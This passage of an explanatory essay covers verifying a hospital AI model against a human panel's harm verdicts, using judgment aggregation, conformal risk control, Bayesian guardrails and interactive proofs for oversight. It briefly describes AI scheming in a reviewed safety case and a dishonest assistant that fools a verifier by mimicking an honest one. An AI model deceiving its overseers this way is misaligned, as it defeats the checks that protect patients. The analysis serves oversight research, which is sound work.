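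A newer verdict may undermine conclusions that relied on the older one. Ferreira and colleagues deal with this by storing observations separately from the learning program. When observations conflict, their method removes only those and restarts the learner from the rest, without repeating any tests. The hospital could similarly keep its case record and rerun the proofs. It would lose the convenience of a functional oracle, whose later answers never overturn a result.

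In simulations on 36 models of real systems, the method from Ferreira and colleagues found the correct model in 95.5 per cent of runs. The usual approach, which repeats each test and takes the majority answer before the learner sees it, did so in 79.5 per cent. Letting some conflicts through and correcting them later worked better than trying to filter them all out first. But a method that fails in about one run in 22 cannot support a one-in-a-million guarantee by itself. Ferreira and colleagues also did not design it for adversaries who plant false answers.

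### Dating the answers

The hospital could also add the date to each question. Monday's verdict becomes $\theta(c,\text{Monday})=1$ and Friday's becomes $\theta(c,\text{Friday})=0$. These answer different questions, so they do not conflict, and the panel counts as functional as long as it votes on each case at most once a day. Both verdicts stay on the record, so the hospital can see when the panel changed its mind.

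The guarantee covers future requests, but the panel has not yet voted on any future date. The verifier cannot apply Monday's verdict to next month's requests unless the hospital adds a premise that verdicts persist, for example that the panel's view of a case stays the same for thirty days. If the panel changes its mind within those thirty days, the contradiction returns.

Adding dates also increases the number of questions. With a separate question for each day of a year, a thousand cases produce 365,000 questions. If the hospital sets no final date, the number of questions is infinite, and Theorem III.2 no longer guarantees that the algorithm finishes.

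### Taking a majority of repeated votes

If the panel's changes of mind are random slips, the hospital can ask several times and take the majority answer. Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, calculate how many repeats are enough. They assume that each answer is wrong with probability at most $\nu$, which must be below one half, and that the errors are independent. If a method needs at most $L$ questions, and the hospital wants every majority answer to be right with probability at least $1-\delta$, it should put each question $r$ times, where $r$ is the smallest odd number with:

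$$r \ \ge\ \frac{2\ln(L/\delta)}{(1-2\nu)^2}$$

With 1,000 questions, an error rate of 10 per cent and $\delta = 0.01$, this requires 37 votes on each case. The hospital has to add $\delta$ to the risk $\varepsilon$ that its guarantee already allows, and a 1 per cent chance of a wrong verdict would be far larger than a risk of one in a million. But $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm, so reducing it to one in a million raises the number of votes only to 65. The error rate $\nu$ has a much larger effect. If the panel errs 40 per cent of the time, even $\delta = 0.01$ requires 577 votes per case, and the number grows without limit as $\nu$ approaches one half. The cases that divide the panel most evenly therefore need the most votes.

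The weak point is the assumption that the panel's votes are independent. Members remember how they voted last time, and a misleading request form misleads them every time they vote. Teh and Goldberg state that their result does not cover correlated or strategic answers.

In the extreme case, asking the same question again is useless because the answer never changes. *Query K-means Clustering and the Double Dixie Cup Problem* (2018) assumes an oracle that may be wrong but always gives the same answer to the same question. Its motivation is crowdsourcing, where many non-experts take their answer from the same first search result. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) similarly assumes "persistent" noise, where chance determines once whether the answer for each case is wrong, and the answer then stays fixed.

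A panel with persistent errors is a functional oracle, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same question, even when that answer is wrong. Its mistakes therefore never produce a contradiction, and the solver runs normally. The solver can detect inconsistent answers but not these consistent errors, which enter $m$ directly.

### Treating the verdict as a chance

Under all three repairs so far, each case has one right entry. The hospital could instead accept that a panel's verdict is partly random, and let $p(x)$ be the probability that the panel would call disclosure $x$ harmful on a given occasion. Monday's and Friday's votes are then two draws from the same distribution, so they do not contradict each other. A case that divides the members has a $p$ near one half, which describes it more accurately than a yes or a no.

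The hospital must then write its rule in terms of $p$. It might allow a disclosure only if $p(x)$ is below 5 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident of that, it would need 59 independent votes on the disclosure, none of them "harmful", because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. The solver can't use these votes directly, because a vote no longer generates an equation that $\theta$ must satisfy. The hospital would instead need a proof that carries statistical error through every step. Some proofs about debates between AI systems already allow for a human judge whose answers vary randomly.

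Keeping a fixed record for a limited time looks like the most practical of these options. The hospital's guarantee already expires after request $T$, so the hospital can keep the record fixed until then and reopen disputed verdicts when it verifies the assistant again. It can use repeated votes for the hardest cases. If the panel decides before request $T$ that a permitted disclosure is harmful, the hospital can immediately order the assistant to refuse it. The hospital should still rerun the verifier, because a caller who is refused may try another way to get the information.

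### Consistent members, inconsistent panel

All these repairs address a panel that gives two answers to the same question. But a panel can also contradict itself when it answers each question only once and every member is consistent.

Suppose the hospital adopts a partial definition: a disclosure is harmful if it sets back the patient's interests and he did not consent to it. A panel, which has three members for now, decides whether each condition is met. A researcher asks for a patient's old psychiatric file, and the patient once signed a vaguely worded consent form. The members judge as follows.

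| | Sets back his interests? | No consent? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | yes | yes | yes |
| Second member | yes | no | no |
| Third member | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The second member thinks that the form covers the request. The third thinks it doesn't, but sees nothing in the file that could hurt the patient. Each member applies the definition correctly. Yet the panel finds, by two votes to one each time, that the disclosure sets back the patient's interests, that he did not consent, and that the disclosure is not harmful.

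The hospital's full panel of twelve can also contradict itself. If four members hold each of these views, both conditions receive eight votes, which passes the threshold of seven, but "harmful" receives only four.

Legal scholars first described the problem in courts with several judges. In their example, three judges must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and he breached it. Two judges find that the contract was valid and two find that he breached it, but only one finds both, so only one finds him liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem the discursive dilemma and give another example, in which three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two agree that the danger is serious, two that the device would work, and two that the loss is bearable, yet all three reject the purchase.

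The votes can happen months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, and then has to vote in September on cuts to other spending. A hospital panel that rules on consent forms one month and psychiatric files another can commit itself in the same way without noticing.

For the solver, this contradiction can be as bad as the one between Monday's and Friday's verdicts. Suppose the engineers treat the three questions as three oracles and write the definition of harm into the formula as an assumption about each case. The verdicts on the psychiatric file contradict the definition, so nothing satisfies the formula, and the synthesis procedure again accepts every design. This time all three oracles are functional, and Theorem III.1 holds throughout because the formula really is unsatisfiable. The engineers have to check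 the verdicts together with the definition, because checking the verdicts alone would find nothing wrong.

### List and Pettit's theorem

A better voting rule might seem to be the answer. List and Pettit prove that none exists if it has to meet some modest-looking conditions. Their theorem concerns a group of two or more people who judge at least two independent propositions, $P$ and $Q$, together with "$P$ and $Q$" and the negation of "$P$ and $Q$". At the hospital, $P$ is "the disclosure sets back his interests" and $Q$ is "he did not consent". The conditions on the voting rule are:

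- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of judgments that rational members could hold.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members exchange their judgments with one another.
- Systematicity: the panel's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

A set of judgments is rational here if it is complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it includes whatever follows from its contents). The theorem is that no rule satisfying the three conditions always gives the panel a rational set of judgments, even if every member's own set is rational.

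The proof for three members uses the table above. Anonymity and systematicity imply that the panel's judgment on a proposition depends only on how many members support it, and in the same way for every proposition. $P$, $Q$, and the negation of "$P$ and $Q$" each have two supporters, so the panel must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "$P$ and $Q$", since it has rejected the negation. But "$P$ and $Q$" implies $P$, which the panel has also rejected.

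List and Pettit extend this to any larger odd number by adding pairs of members whose votes cancel out. For an even number, such as the hospital's twelve, they construct a tie between "$P$ and $Q$" and its negation, so the panel must accept both or neither.

The hospital's threshold of seven already departs from systematicity, because six votes are enough for "not harmful" but too few for "harmful". The split into three groups of four shows that the panel can still contradict itself despite this departure.

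### Voting on premises or on conclusions

The hospital can avoid the theorem's result by giving up one of the theorem's conditions. Systematicity is the most natural one to give up, and there are two simple ways to do it. In premise voting, the panel votes on interests and on consent, and the definition is applied to those votes to determine whether the disclosure is harmful. Disclosing the psychiatric file then counts as harmful. In conclusion voting, the panel votes only on "harmful", and the same disclosure counts as harmless.

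Either method gives the solver consistent input, provided that the engineers use only the votes the method calls for. With conclusion voting, the panel decides each disclosure directly, but its reasons aren't recorded, so the verifier can't apply the panel's view of a consent form to the next case that involves one. Premise voting lets the verifier reuse those views, but the panel may have to stand by a verdict that most or even all of its members reject, as the pay-rise example shows. People also disagree about what counts as a premise. List and Pettit observe that one person may judge consent first and then harm, while another may be surer that something is harmful than of any reason why.

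If the panel reports harm, premise voting and conclusion voting can differ in accuracy. Suppose a disclosure is harmful, and each of three members judges each condition correctly with probability 0.8, independently. Under premise voting, the majority is right about any one condition with probability 0.896, and about both with probability $0.896^2 \approx 0.80$. Under conclusion voting, a member votes "harmful" only after judging both conditions correctly, which has probability 0.64, so a majority votes "harmful" with probability 0.70. Premise voting therefore misses 20 per cent of such harms, and conclusion voting misses 30 per cent. With $d = 0.001$, the limit $d/(1-m)$ is about 0.00125 for premise voting and 0.00142 for conclusion voting.

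Premise voting raises slightly more false alarms. If the patient did consent but the disclosure still sets back his interests, premise voting wrongly finds the disclosure harmful about 9 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for the alternative. On these figures, the hospital should still prefer premise voting, because the guarantee limits harm and allows false alarms. This conclusion assumes that the definition is right and that the members' errors are independent, and it may not hold if an assistant searches for harmful disclosures that the panel will miss.

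If the panel decides what harm is, the hospital cannot choose a voting procedure for its accuracy, because the psychiatric file counts as harmful or harmless only under a given procedure. The hospital has to stipulate one, which partly determines what "harmful" means before anybody votes.

The other ways to avoid contradiction also have drawbacks. The hospital could give up anonymity and let a chair decide whenever the majority judgments conflict, but the chair's opinion would then decide the hardest cases. It could instead rely on the members' views fitting a pattern that List and Pettit describe. With an odd number of members, majority judgments are consistent if the members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. The panel's judgments then match those of the member in the middle, who is consistent. No ordering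 of the three members in the table works, and a proof that covers future votes would have to assume that such an ordering will always exist.

The hospital could also avoid the problem by asking about fewer propositions that are connected to each other. *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2009) characterises the sets of propositions on which a group can vote one at a time and still satisfy requirements such as anonymity. Verdicts on unrelated disclosures don't cause this problem, because no definition links them.

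Finally, the panel could give up completeness and sometimes return no verdict. If it votes on $k$ propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one, it stays consistent by accepting only what more than $(k-1)/k$ of its members support. For interests, consent and harm, $k$ is 3, so a panel of twelve needs nine votes. At most three members then dissent from each accepted proposition, so at least three members accept them all. Those members are each consistent, so the accepted propositions are consistent too. In the split into three groups of four, nothing gets nine votes, so the panel returns no verdict on the psychiatric file.

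List and Pettit think that a group which decides only when its members largely agree would usually get nothing done. A hospital can handle this better than most groups because it can tell the assistant to refuse whenever the panel has no verdict. But refusals have drawbacks too, and they become more common as the hospital links more questions. With twelve linked questions, more than eleven twelfths of the panel must agree, so a single dissenting member can block any verdict.

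## What can be checked before the panel has spoken?

The repairs for contradictory verdicts all apply to votes the panel has already cast. But the verifier has to finish before the assistant starts work, when the panel has voted on few or none of the cases that matter.

Outside reviewers found a larger version of this gap in April 2026. Google DeepMind had published a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the safety case did not define "severe harm". In a related document, DeepMind had said that a self-driving car crash was not severe, because human drivers crash regularly. It had classed the permanent destruction of humanity as severe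 and left society to decide about everything in between.

The reviewers could not consult "society" as a panel because it has no defined membership, voting rule or meetings. They held that an external review is impossible until somebody fully defines the property under review, and they set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, from a single incident. They drew on two official scales that differ somewhat. By their account, New York's RAISE Act counts death or severe injury to more than 50 people as catastrophic, while the "severe" band of Britain's National Protective Security Authority starts at 101 deaths.

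The threshold for severe harm affects which incidents count as evidence. One premise of DeepMind's argument was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers offered two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software release. Only the CrowdStrike incident exceeds the reviewers' threshold, so by their definition the Knight Capital loss does not refute the premise.

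The hospital's auditor is better off, because she knows the panel's twelve members and its voting rule. Before they vote, she can still prove any claim that holds for every possible panel. She can also make assumptions about this panel, predict its votes, or leave the question until a request arrives.

### Proving it for every possible panel

To a solver that has no verdicts, the panel is an unknown function $\theta$ from cases to 0 or 1. The auditor can ask for a design that obeys the hospital's rule whatever that function is. Because the design may now consult the panel before it acts, its behaviour depends on $\theta$, so write $g_\theta(x)=1$ if it makes disclosure $x$ when the panel is $\theta$. The property is:

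$$\text{for every } \theta \text{ and every } x:\quad \text{if } g_\theta(x)=1 \text{ then } \theta(x)=0$$

A simple gate between the assistant and the outgoing mail has this property. It sends each draft to the panel and releases the draft only if the panel votes "harmless". The verifier needs to read only the gate's code. It doesn't need to examine the language model that writes the drafts, since nothing the model writes is sent except through the gate.

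A design with the property must ask the panel about every disclosure it makes. Suppose a design makes disclosure $x$ without asking about $x$. A second panel could agree with the first on every other case but call $x$ harmful. The design would receive the same answers from both panels, so it would also disclose $x$ under the second, which breaks the rule. Designers therefore need some knowledge of the panel to skip even one question.

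The proof also holds if the hospital replaces all twelve panel members or lowers the voting threshold from seven to six. But it equally covers a panel that approves everything. With that panel, the assistant could email every file to every employer and the theorem would remain true. The theorem shows that the assistant asks the panel and obeys its answer, but not that the outcome is harmless.

Asking the panel and obeying its answer is enough to avoid harm if the panel decides what harm is. If the panel only reports harm, any harm that still occurs is one the panel missed. Then $m$ equals 1, and the limit $d/(1-m)$ is no use because its denominator is zero.

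The theorem also applies to cases as the panel sees them. When the former partner calls at night and claims to be the patient's sister, the panel votes as if the sister had called. The verifier can prove that the gate forwards the caller's words unedited, but not that the caller is telling the truth.

### Assuming axioms about the panel

A hospital that wants to ask fewer questions can write down what it thinks it knows about the panel and let the verifier reason from that. Here are two plausible axioms:

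- Ordering doctor: the panel never calls it harmful to send a test result to the doctor who ordered the test.
- Less is safer: if the panel would pass a disclosure, it would also pass any extract from it, sent to the same recipient for the same purpose.

The first axiom spares the panel from reviewing much of the hospital's routine traffic. The second lets one vote settle many cases. If the panel passes a discharge summary with twenty items, the axiom settles more than a million extracts, because there are $2^{20}$ ways to keep or drop each item. The verifier can then prove that if both axioms hold, the assistant makes no disclosure that the panel would call harmful.

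Suppose, however, that the summary reports a positive HIV test and a second test showing that the first was a false alarm. The panel approves sending the full summary to the patient's new dentist. It would judge it harmful to send an extract with only the first result, but the verified design may send that extract. The theorem is still valid, but its condition is false, so the hospital can no longer rely on any conclusion that used the second axiom, for this patient or any other. A failure of the first axiom would do less damage. If it fails because the doctor who ordered the test has since lost his licence, the errors are confined to results sent to doctors like him.

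A false axiom becomes more dangerous when the panel starts voting. Once the panel condemns the extract, its verdict contradicts the axiom, and a solver given both as premises will accept any design, as it did with Monday's and Friday's votes. The hospital therefore has to test its axioms together with each new verdict. Because a single vote can refute an axiom about all future requests but no number of votes can confirm it, the most useful early questions for the panel are the ones where an axiom looks weakest.

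*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translated a large part of the 1981 statute into rules for the programming language Prolog. The Act leaves several vague phrases undefined, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The program treated every such phrase as satisfied and included that assumption in its answer: "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." The hospital's certificate could likewise guarantee no harmful disclosures on the condition that, whenever the panel passes a text, it also passes every extract from that text. This is honest as long as anyone who quotes the certificate to patients includes the condition.

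### Training a surrogate on the panel's votes

Instead of axioms, the hospital can give the verifier the surrogate $\hat{H}$, a model trained on the panel's past votes. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) shows how a proof can use such a component. It proposes "specification networks", neural networks trained to recognise a property that nobody can write as a formula. A logical specification then refers to the network wherever it would have used a written definition. For the hospital:

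$$\text{for every } x:\quad \text{if } \hat{H}(x)=1 \text{ then } g(x)=0$$

Unlike a panel, a trained network is explicit arithmetic, so a solver can reason about all its inputs at once. The method translates its specifications into a form that existing neural network verifiers accept. The verifiers it names date from 2017 to 2019 and handle networks far smaller than a modern language model, so the hospital might need a small surrogate.

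A successful proof would cover every input, including untested ones, but it would rely on the surrogate's verdicts instead of the panel's. The hospital can only estimate from a sample how often the two match.

Suppose the hospital fixes the assistant, including its surrogate, and draws 3,000 requests at random from those it receives. The assistant responds to each one, and the panel checks every response and calls none harmful, so the surrogate has missed nothing in the sample. Let $q$ be the true probability that the assistant's response to a request is one the panel would call harmful. If the cases are independent, the chance of 3,000 clean results is $(1-q)^{3000}$. The largest $q$ that would still produce such a clean sample 5 per cent of the time satisfies:

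$$(1-q)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

The hospital can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent, the value of $d$ in the earlier calculations.

A rate of 0.1 per cent is still far from the hospital's goal. It makes at least one such disclosure more likely than not within about 700 requests, whereas the guarantee allowed a chance of perhaps one in a million for the whole period. To show even a per-request rate of one in a million, the panel would have to check three million responses and object to none. At a minute per response, 3,000 checks take 50 hours, and three million take 50,000 hours, or about thirty years of full-time work.

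### Choosing how cautious the surrogate should be

In the calculation above, the hospital had already chosen the surrogate's settings. Conformal risk control, a family of statistical methods, uses the panel's votes to choose them. The surrogate scores each draft, and a higher score means greater confidence that the draft is harmless. The assistant sends only drafts that score at least $\lambda$. The hospital wants the share of harmful drafts among those sent to be at most a target $\alpha$.

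For each candidate $\lambda$, the hospital takes the $n_\lambda$ drafts in its sample that pass, finds the share $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ that the panel called harmful, and adds a margin for bad luck. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, writes the standard test as:

$$\hat{R}(\lambda) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n_\lambda}} \ \le\ \alpha$$

The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it step by step. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true share of harmful drafts is then within the target.

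Stopping at the first failure matters because a hospital that tried many thresholds and kept the most convenient would be selecting for those that passed by luck. *IntroConformal* (2026) addresses the same problem in filtering non-factual claims from the answers models give to questions about images. By its calculation, thresholds tested one at a time for a 10 per cent risk jointly support a limit of only 17 per cent.

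The margin also depends on the formula used. For 3,000 clean results and 95 per cent confidence, the standard test gives a margin of 2.5 per cent, about 25 times the exact figure of 0.1 per cent, because it allows for outcomes that vary as much as possible, although these did not vary at all. A second formula that Kotte considers uses the observed variation and gives about 0.3 per cent.

The guarantee can hold even if the surrogate is inaccurate, though a poor score leads to more refusals. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes the score in such methods as an imperfect proxy for the true loss, and the panel's votes correct for its faults. The paper also warns that using a language model to tidy up a text after filtering can introduce new false claims. Similarly, if the hospital's assistant polishes a message after the surrogate has scored it, the final version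 goes out unchecked.

Kotte also derives a minimum number of refusals. Let $\mu$ be the share of harmful responses if the assistant answered everyone, and $p$ the share of requests that it does answer. Harms among the answered requests make up at most $\alpha p$ of all requests, and at worst every refused request would have led to harm:

$$\mu \ \le\ \alpha p + (1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad 1-p \ \ge\ \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

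If one request in ten comes from a prying person, and answering such people always does harm, then $\mu$ is 0.1. With a target of 0.001, the assistant must refuse at least 9.9 per cent of requests. With a perfect surrogate, it would refuse only prying people, but with a weak one it must also refuse many honest doctors to reach the same target.

### Cases drawn in a different way

These limits hold only for requests that come from the same source as the sample. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, in cases where the model's unfiltered error rate was above the target. The true error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A method that adjusts the threshold as errors come in also failed on those transfers, at all seven settings tried. A monitor given the correct answer every time certified none of the 16, which was the right result. Kotte's models extracted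 information and answered questions rather than judging harm, so the failure rate at a hospital might be quite different. But a hospital's requests do change, for instance when a new insurer starts writing in or when prying callers learn which stories work. The assistant's own behaviour can also change which requests arrive.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses *conformal decision theory* to oversee AI agents. This method controls risk without assuming anything about where the cases come from, but it controls only the long-run average. A low average over the following years does not help a patient whose stalker finds her in the first week.

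An average error rate can conceal harm to a small group even when the source stays the same. Suppose one call in a thousand concerns a patient who is hiding from somebody. A sample of 3,000 calls would contain about three such calls. If the assistant handles all three correctly, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its error rate for these patients is still $1-0.05^{1/3}$, or 63 per cent. The hospital's overall figure of 0.1 per cent is correct, but it gives almost no information about the error rate for these patients, who are most at risk.

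*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in AI agents that act by filling in structured commands. Text from a stranger may reasonably influence the body of an email, but it should never determine the recipient. If a method certifies only the whole command, many harmless fields can hide a rare failure in the dangerous one, so the paper gives each type of field its own threshold and risk limit. In tests with six language models, this method kept to those limits more consistently than the alternatives, including under attack, though the formal guarantee requires data comparable to the calibration data, or fresh calibration. The hospital could set separate limits for recipients, diagnoses and locations, or for patients in hiding, but each limit needs its own sample. To certify a limit of 0.1 per cent for patients in hiding, the panel would have to check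 3,000 of their calls, and the hospital would receive about three million calls before it had that many.

### Asking when the request arrives

The hospital could avoid predicting the panel by asking it at run time. The nationality program handled the Act's more concrete terms this way. It reduced "British citizen" to conditions on simpler facts, such as when and where somebody was born, and then asked its user for those facts. Sergot and colleagues could therefore write the rules before anybody knew the facts about Peter. The software that handled the questions could also show a user, on request, how the program had reached an answer.

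The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the program took dates and places from its user but assumed good character. Harm is much more like good character than like a date of birth, since a panel needs time to judge it and different panels may disagree. Neither system detects a wrong answer, either. If the user gives the wrong place of birth, the program validly derives a false conclusion from it.

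Before the panel has voted, the hospital can prove only properties that hold for every possible panel, namely that the gate requests permission to release a draft and follows the panel's decision. The proof that no draft leaves without permission holds even if the panel never answers. Proving that a doctor eventually gets a reply requires the further assumption that the panel votes in time.

That assumption requires a lot of the panel's time. If the hospital receives 2,000 requests a day and the panel spends three minutes on each, the panel needs 100 hours a day. The hospital can reduce this by letting the surrogate decide cases where its confidence is high and sending the rest to the panel. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* mentions a similar scheme in which weak automated judges pass uncertain cases to stronger ones. If 5 per cent of requests go to the panel, the panel needs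 five hours a day, but the proof for every panel no longer applies to the other 95 per cent, which now depend on the surrogate. Interactive proofs, in which an untrusted system has to convince a judge who checks only a little, might also reduce the panel's load.

The assistant also needs a default while it waits for the panel. Refusing is the natural choice because it discloses nothing and keeps the gate's theorem true, but it could also keep a patient's allergies from an emergency doctor who needs to know them within a minute.

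When a newborn baby is found abandoned in the United Kingdom, nobody may know where the baby was born or who the parents are. The Nationality Act treats the baby as born in the country to a parent who qualifies, "unless the contrary is shown", so lawmakers chose a default in the child's favour. The hospital could likewise set a different default for each kind of request. It might refuse to name wards but give allergy information to its own emergency department.

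If the system discloses by default, the proof can't hold for every possible panel, because some possible panel would call that disclosure harmful. The hospital has to either get the panel's vote in advance on disclosing allergies in an emergency, or add an axiom that the panel would approve. Voting in advance seems clearly better, since it takes one meeting and leaves a record.

### Keeping several meanings of harm open

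Before the panel has judged an action, the system could also calculate a cautious estimate of the risk. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if its probability of harm might be too high. The designers describe harm, possibly in ordinary language, and the system considers many theories, each of which combines an account of how the world works with an interpretation of "harm". As data arrives, the system uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to theories that predict it well.

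They explain the method with a committee of "wise" humans, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as the correct member's. The guardrail therefore uses the highest estimate from the theories that the data has not made too implausible. The committee's members stand for rival theories inside the machine, whereas the hospital's panel is made up of people.

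To decide which theories to keep, the system ranks them by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction $\beta$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If $K$ is the set it keeps, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every moment:

$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \ \le\ \max_{i \in K}\ \Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)$$

This requires the true theory to be among those considered, and $\beta$ to be smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's initial weight.

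Suppose a historian asks for an old psychiatric file, and the system is considering three interpretations of "harm":

| What counts as harm | Weight | Chance that the disclosure is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A concrete setback, such as a lost job | 0.6 | 0.1% |
| Setbacks and distress to living relatives | 0.3 | 2% |
| Any loss of privacy | 0.1 | 90% |

The weighted average is 9.7 per cent. With $\beta = 0.2$, the system drops the third interpretation because its weight of 0.1 is less than a fifth of the total. The limit is then 2 per cent. But if the true interpretation started with a weight of 0.1 and the hospital wants 95 per cent confidence, $\beta$ must be below 0.005. The system then keeps all three interpretations, so the limit is 90 per cent and the historian gets nothing.

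The hospital has avoided choosing between definitions of harm, but it now applies the strictest plausible one to everything. Bengio and colleagues (2024) list this overcaution as an open problem, and their experiment illustrates it. A simulated agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown payoffs, and a payoff above a set level counted as an explosion that ended the game. With $\beta$ close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every choice, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With $\beta$ close to 1, it blocked little and the agent often exploded. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that averaged over the theories.

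A hospital that believes its panel reports harm rather than defines it can't rely on the panel's votes to teach the system this. On one theory, a disclosure is harmful when it really does harm; on another, it is harmful when somebody *records* it as harmful. As long as the records are right, both theories predict the same data, so their relative weights never change. If the panel lets a real harm pass, the record fits the second theory better, and the system moves toward the wrong interpretation. A small enough $\beta$ will very probably keep both theories in the set while the records are still correct, so the guardrail can follow the more cautious one.

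Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, build a similar guardrail into a design called Scientist AI. A trained Predictor estimates the probability that statements in ordinary language are true, including statements about a harmful event $H$ that the designers specify. The system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of $H$ too much compared with withholding it. This assumes withholding is the safe default. Bengio and colleagues say the threshold needs a separate analysis where silence is itself risky, as with the allergies.

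They call the choice of $H$ a normative question and do not try to answer it. In their view, a definition that could withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their main theorem takes $H$ as given and limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose use behind the guardrail would still raise the odds of $H$ beyond a set limit:

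$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \ \le\ C \times R$$

To define $R$, the paper groups Predictors by how far their answers depart from the ideal ones. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and $C$ limits how much training can multiply that share. Nobody can directly compute either number in practice, but the paper argues that both should be small.

The argument for a small $R$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot severely harms 100 users after the guardrail wrongly passes 100 critical messages to each. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$. This figure is meant only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

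The hospital's problem is different because a single error can cause the harm. If the guardrail wrongly passes the night call, the former partner learns which ward the patient is on, and the same arithmetic gives one in a hundred. The 2026 paper therefore limits its argument to harms that one mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, and excludes honest mistakes that come from too little data. That argument might help protect the hospital from an assistant that gradually leaks the whole database, but it offers little protection against one wrong answer on the telephone.

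## How few questions can the panel be asked?

Suppose a university asks the hospital for 1,000 old case notes for a history project. The hospital will release the collection only if the panel would call none of the notes harmful to release. At three minutes a note, the panel would need 50 hours to read them all. The assistant has read them and claims that every one is harmless. The assistant could be mistaken or dishonest, so the hospital wants to test the claim by asking the panel a few questions instead of a thousand.

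### Convincing a judge who checks only a little

The theory of interactive proofs deals with problems of this kind. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier can question the prover before accepting or rejecting the claim. A protocol is complete if an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim. It is sound if no prover can get the verifier to accept a false one. Each property may fail with small probability.

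Weak verifiers can do surprisingly well. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, which means that a fast verifier can settle, by questioning a prover, exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The PCP theorem, from the same decade, shows that a prover can encode any efficiently checkable written proof so that the verifier has a real chance of spotting an error by reading just three bits, chosen at random.

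Both results rely on turning a computation into polynomials. Suppose the prover reports a list of 1,000 numbers, one of which is false. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 999 passes through the reported list, and a different one passes through the true list. Two such polynomials can agree at no more than 999 points. If the verifier picks one of a billion points at random, the two will agree there at most about one time in a million, so a single check will almost always expose the false number. To make this check, the verifier must work out the correct value at that point, which it does from the mathematical definition of the computation.

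A panel has no such definition. It has verdicts on notes 17 and 18, but none on note 17.5, and no formula from which the verifier could work one out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are false for computations that may consult a black box, or "oracle". A proof "relativizes" if it still works with any oracle, and the proofs of these two theorems do not. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute therefore considers an interactive proof relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes.

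### When the result depends on every answer

Without the polynomials, the verifier can still spot-check the notes. If one of the thousand notes is harmful and the panel reads 100 chosen at random, it finds the harmful note 10 per cent of the time. To find it 95 per cent of the time, the panel must read 950.

A better protocol for questioning the assistant would not greatly reduce the number of questions the panel must answer. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol can efficiently verify every computation that consults an oracle. Chen and colleagues explain the intuition that if an output is correct only when all of many answers are correct, the verifier has to check every answer.

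*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes the hard case as a table. In a simplified version, each row is a molecule, each column is a laboratory test, and an entry is 0 if the molecule passes the test. The prover claims that some molecule passes every test. The entries are independent random bits, so reading one gives no information about the others.

Their argument about this table can be adapted to the case notes. Suppose note 613 is the only harmful one. A cheating assistant imagines a panel that passes all 1,000 notes, and says exactly what an honest assistant would say if that panel were real. The imagined panel and the real one differ only on note 613, so a verifier that never asks about that note sees the same conversation with either panel. It therefore reaches the same decision, although it should accept with the imagined panel and reject with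 the real one. Since the harmful note could be any of the thousand, the verifier has to ask about nearly all of them.

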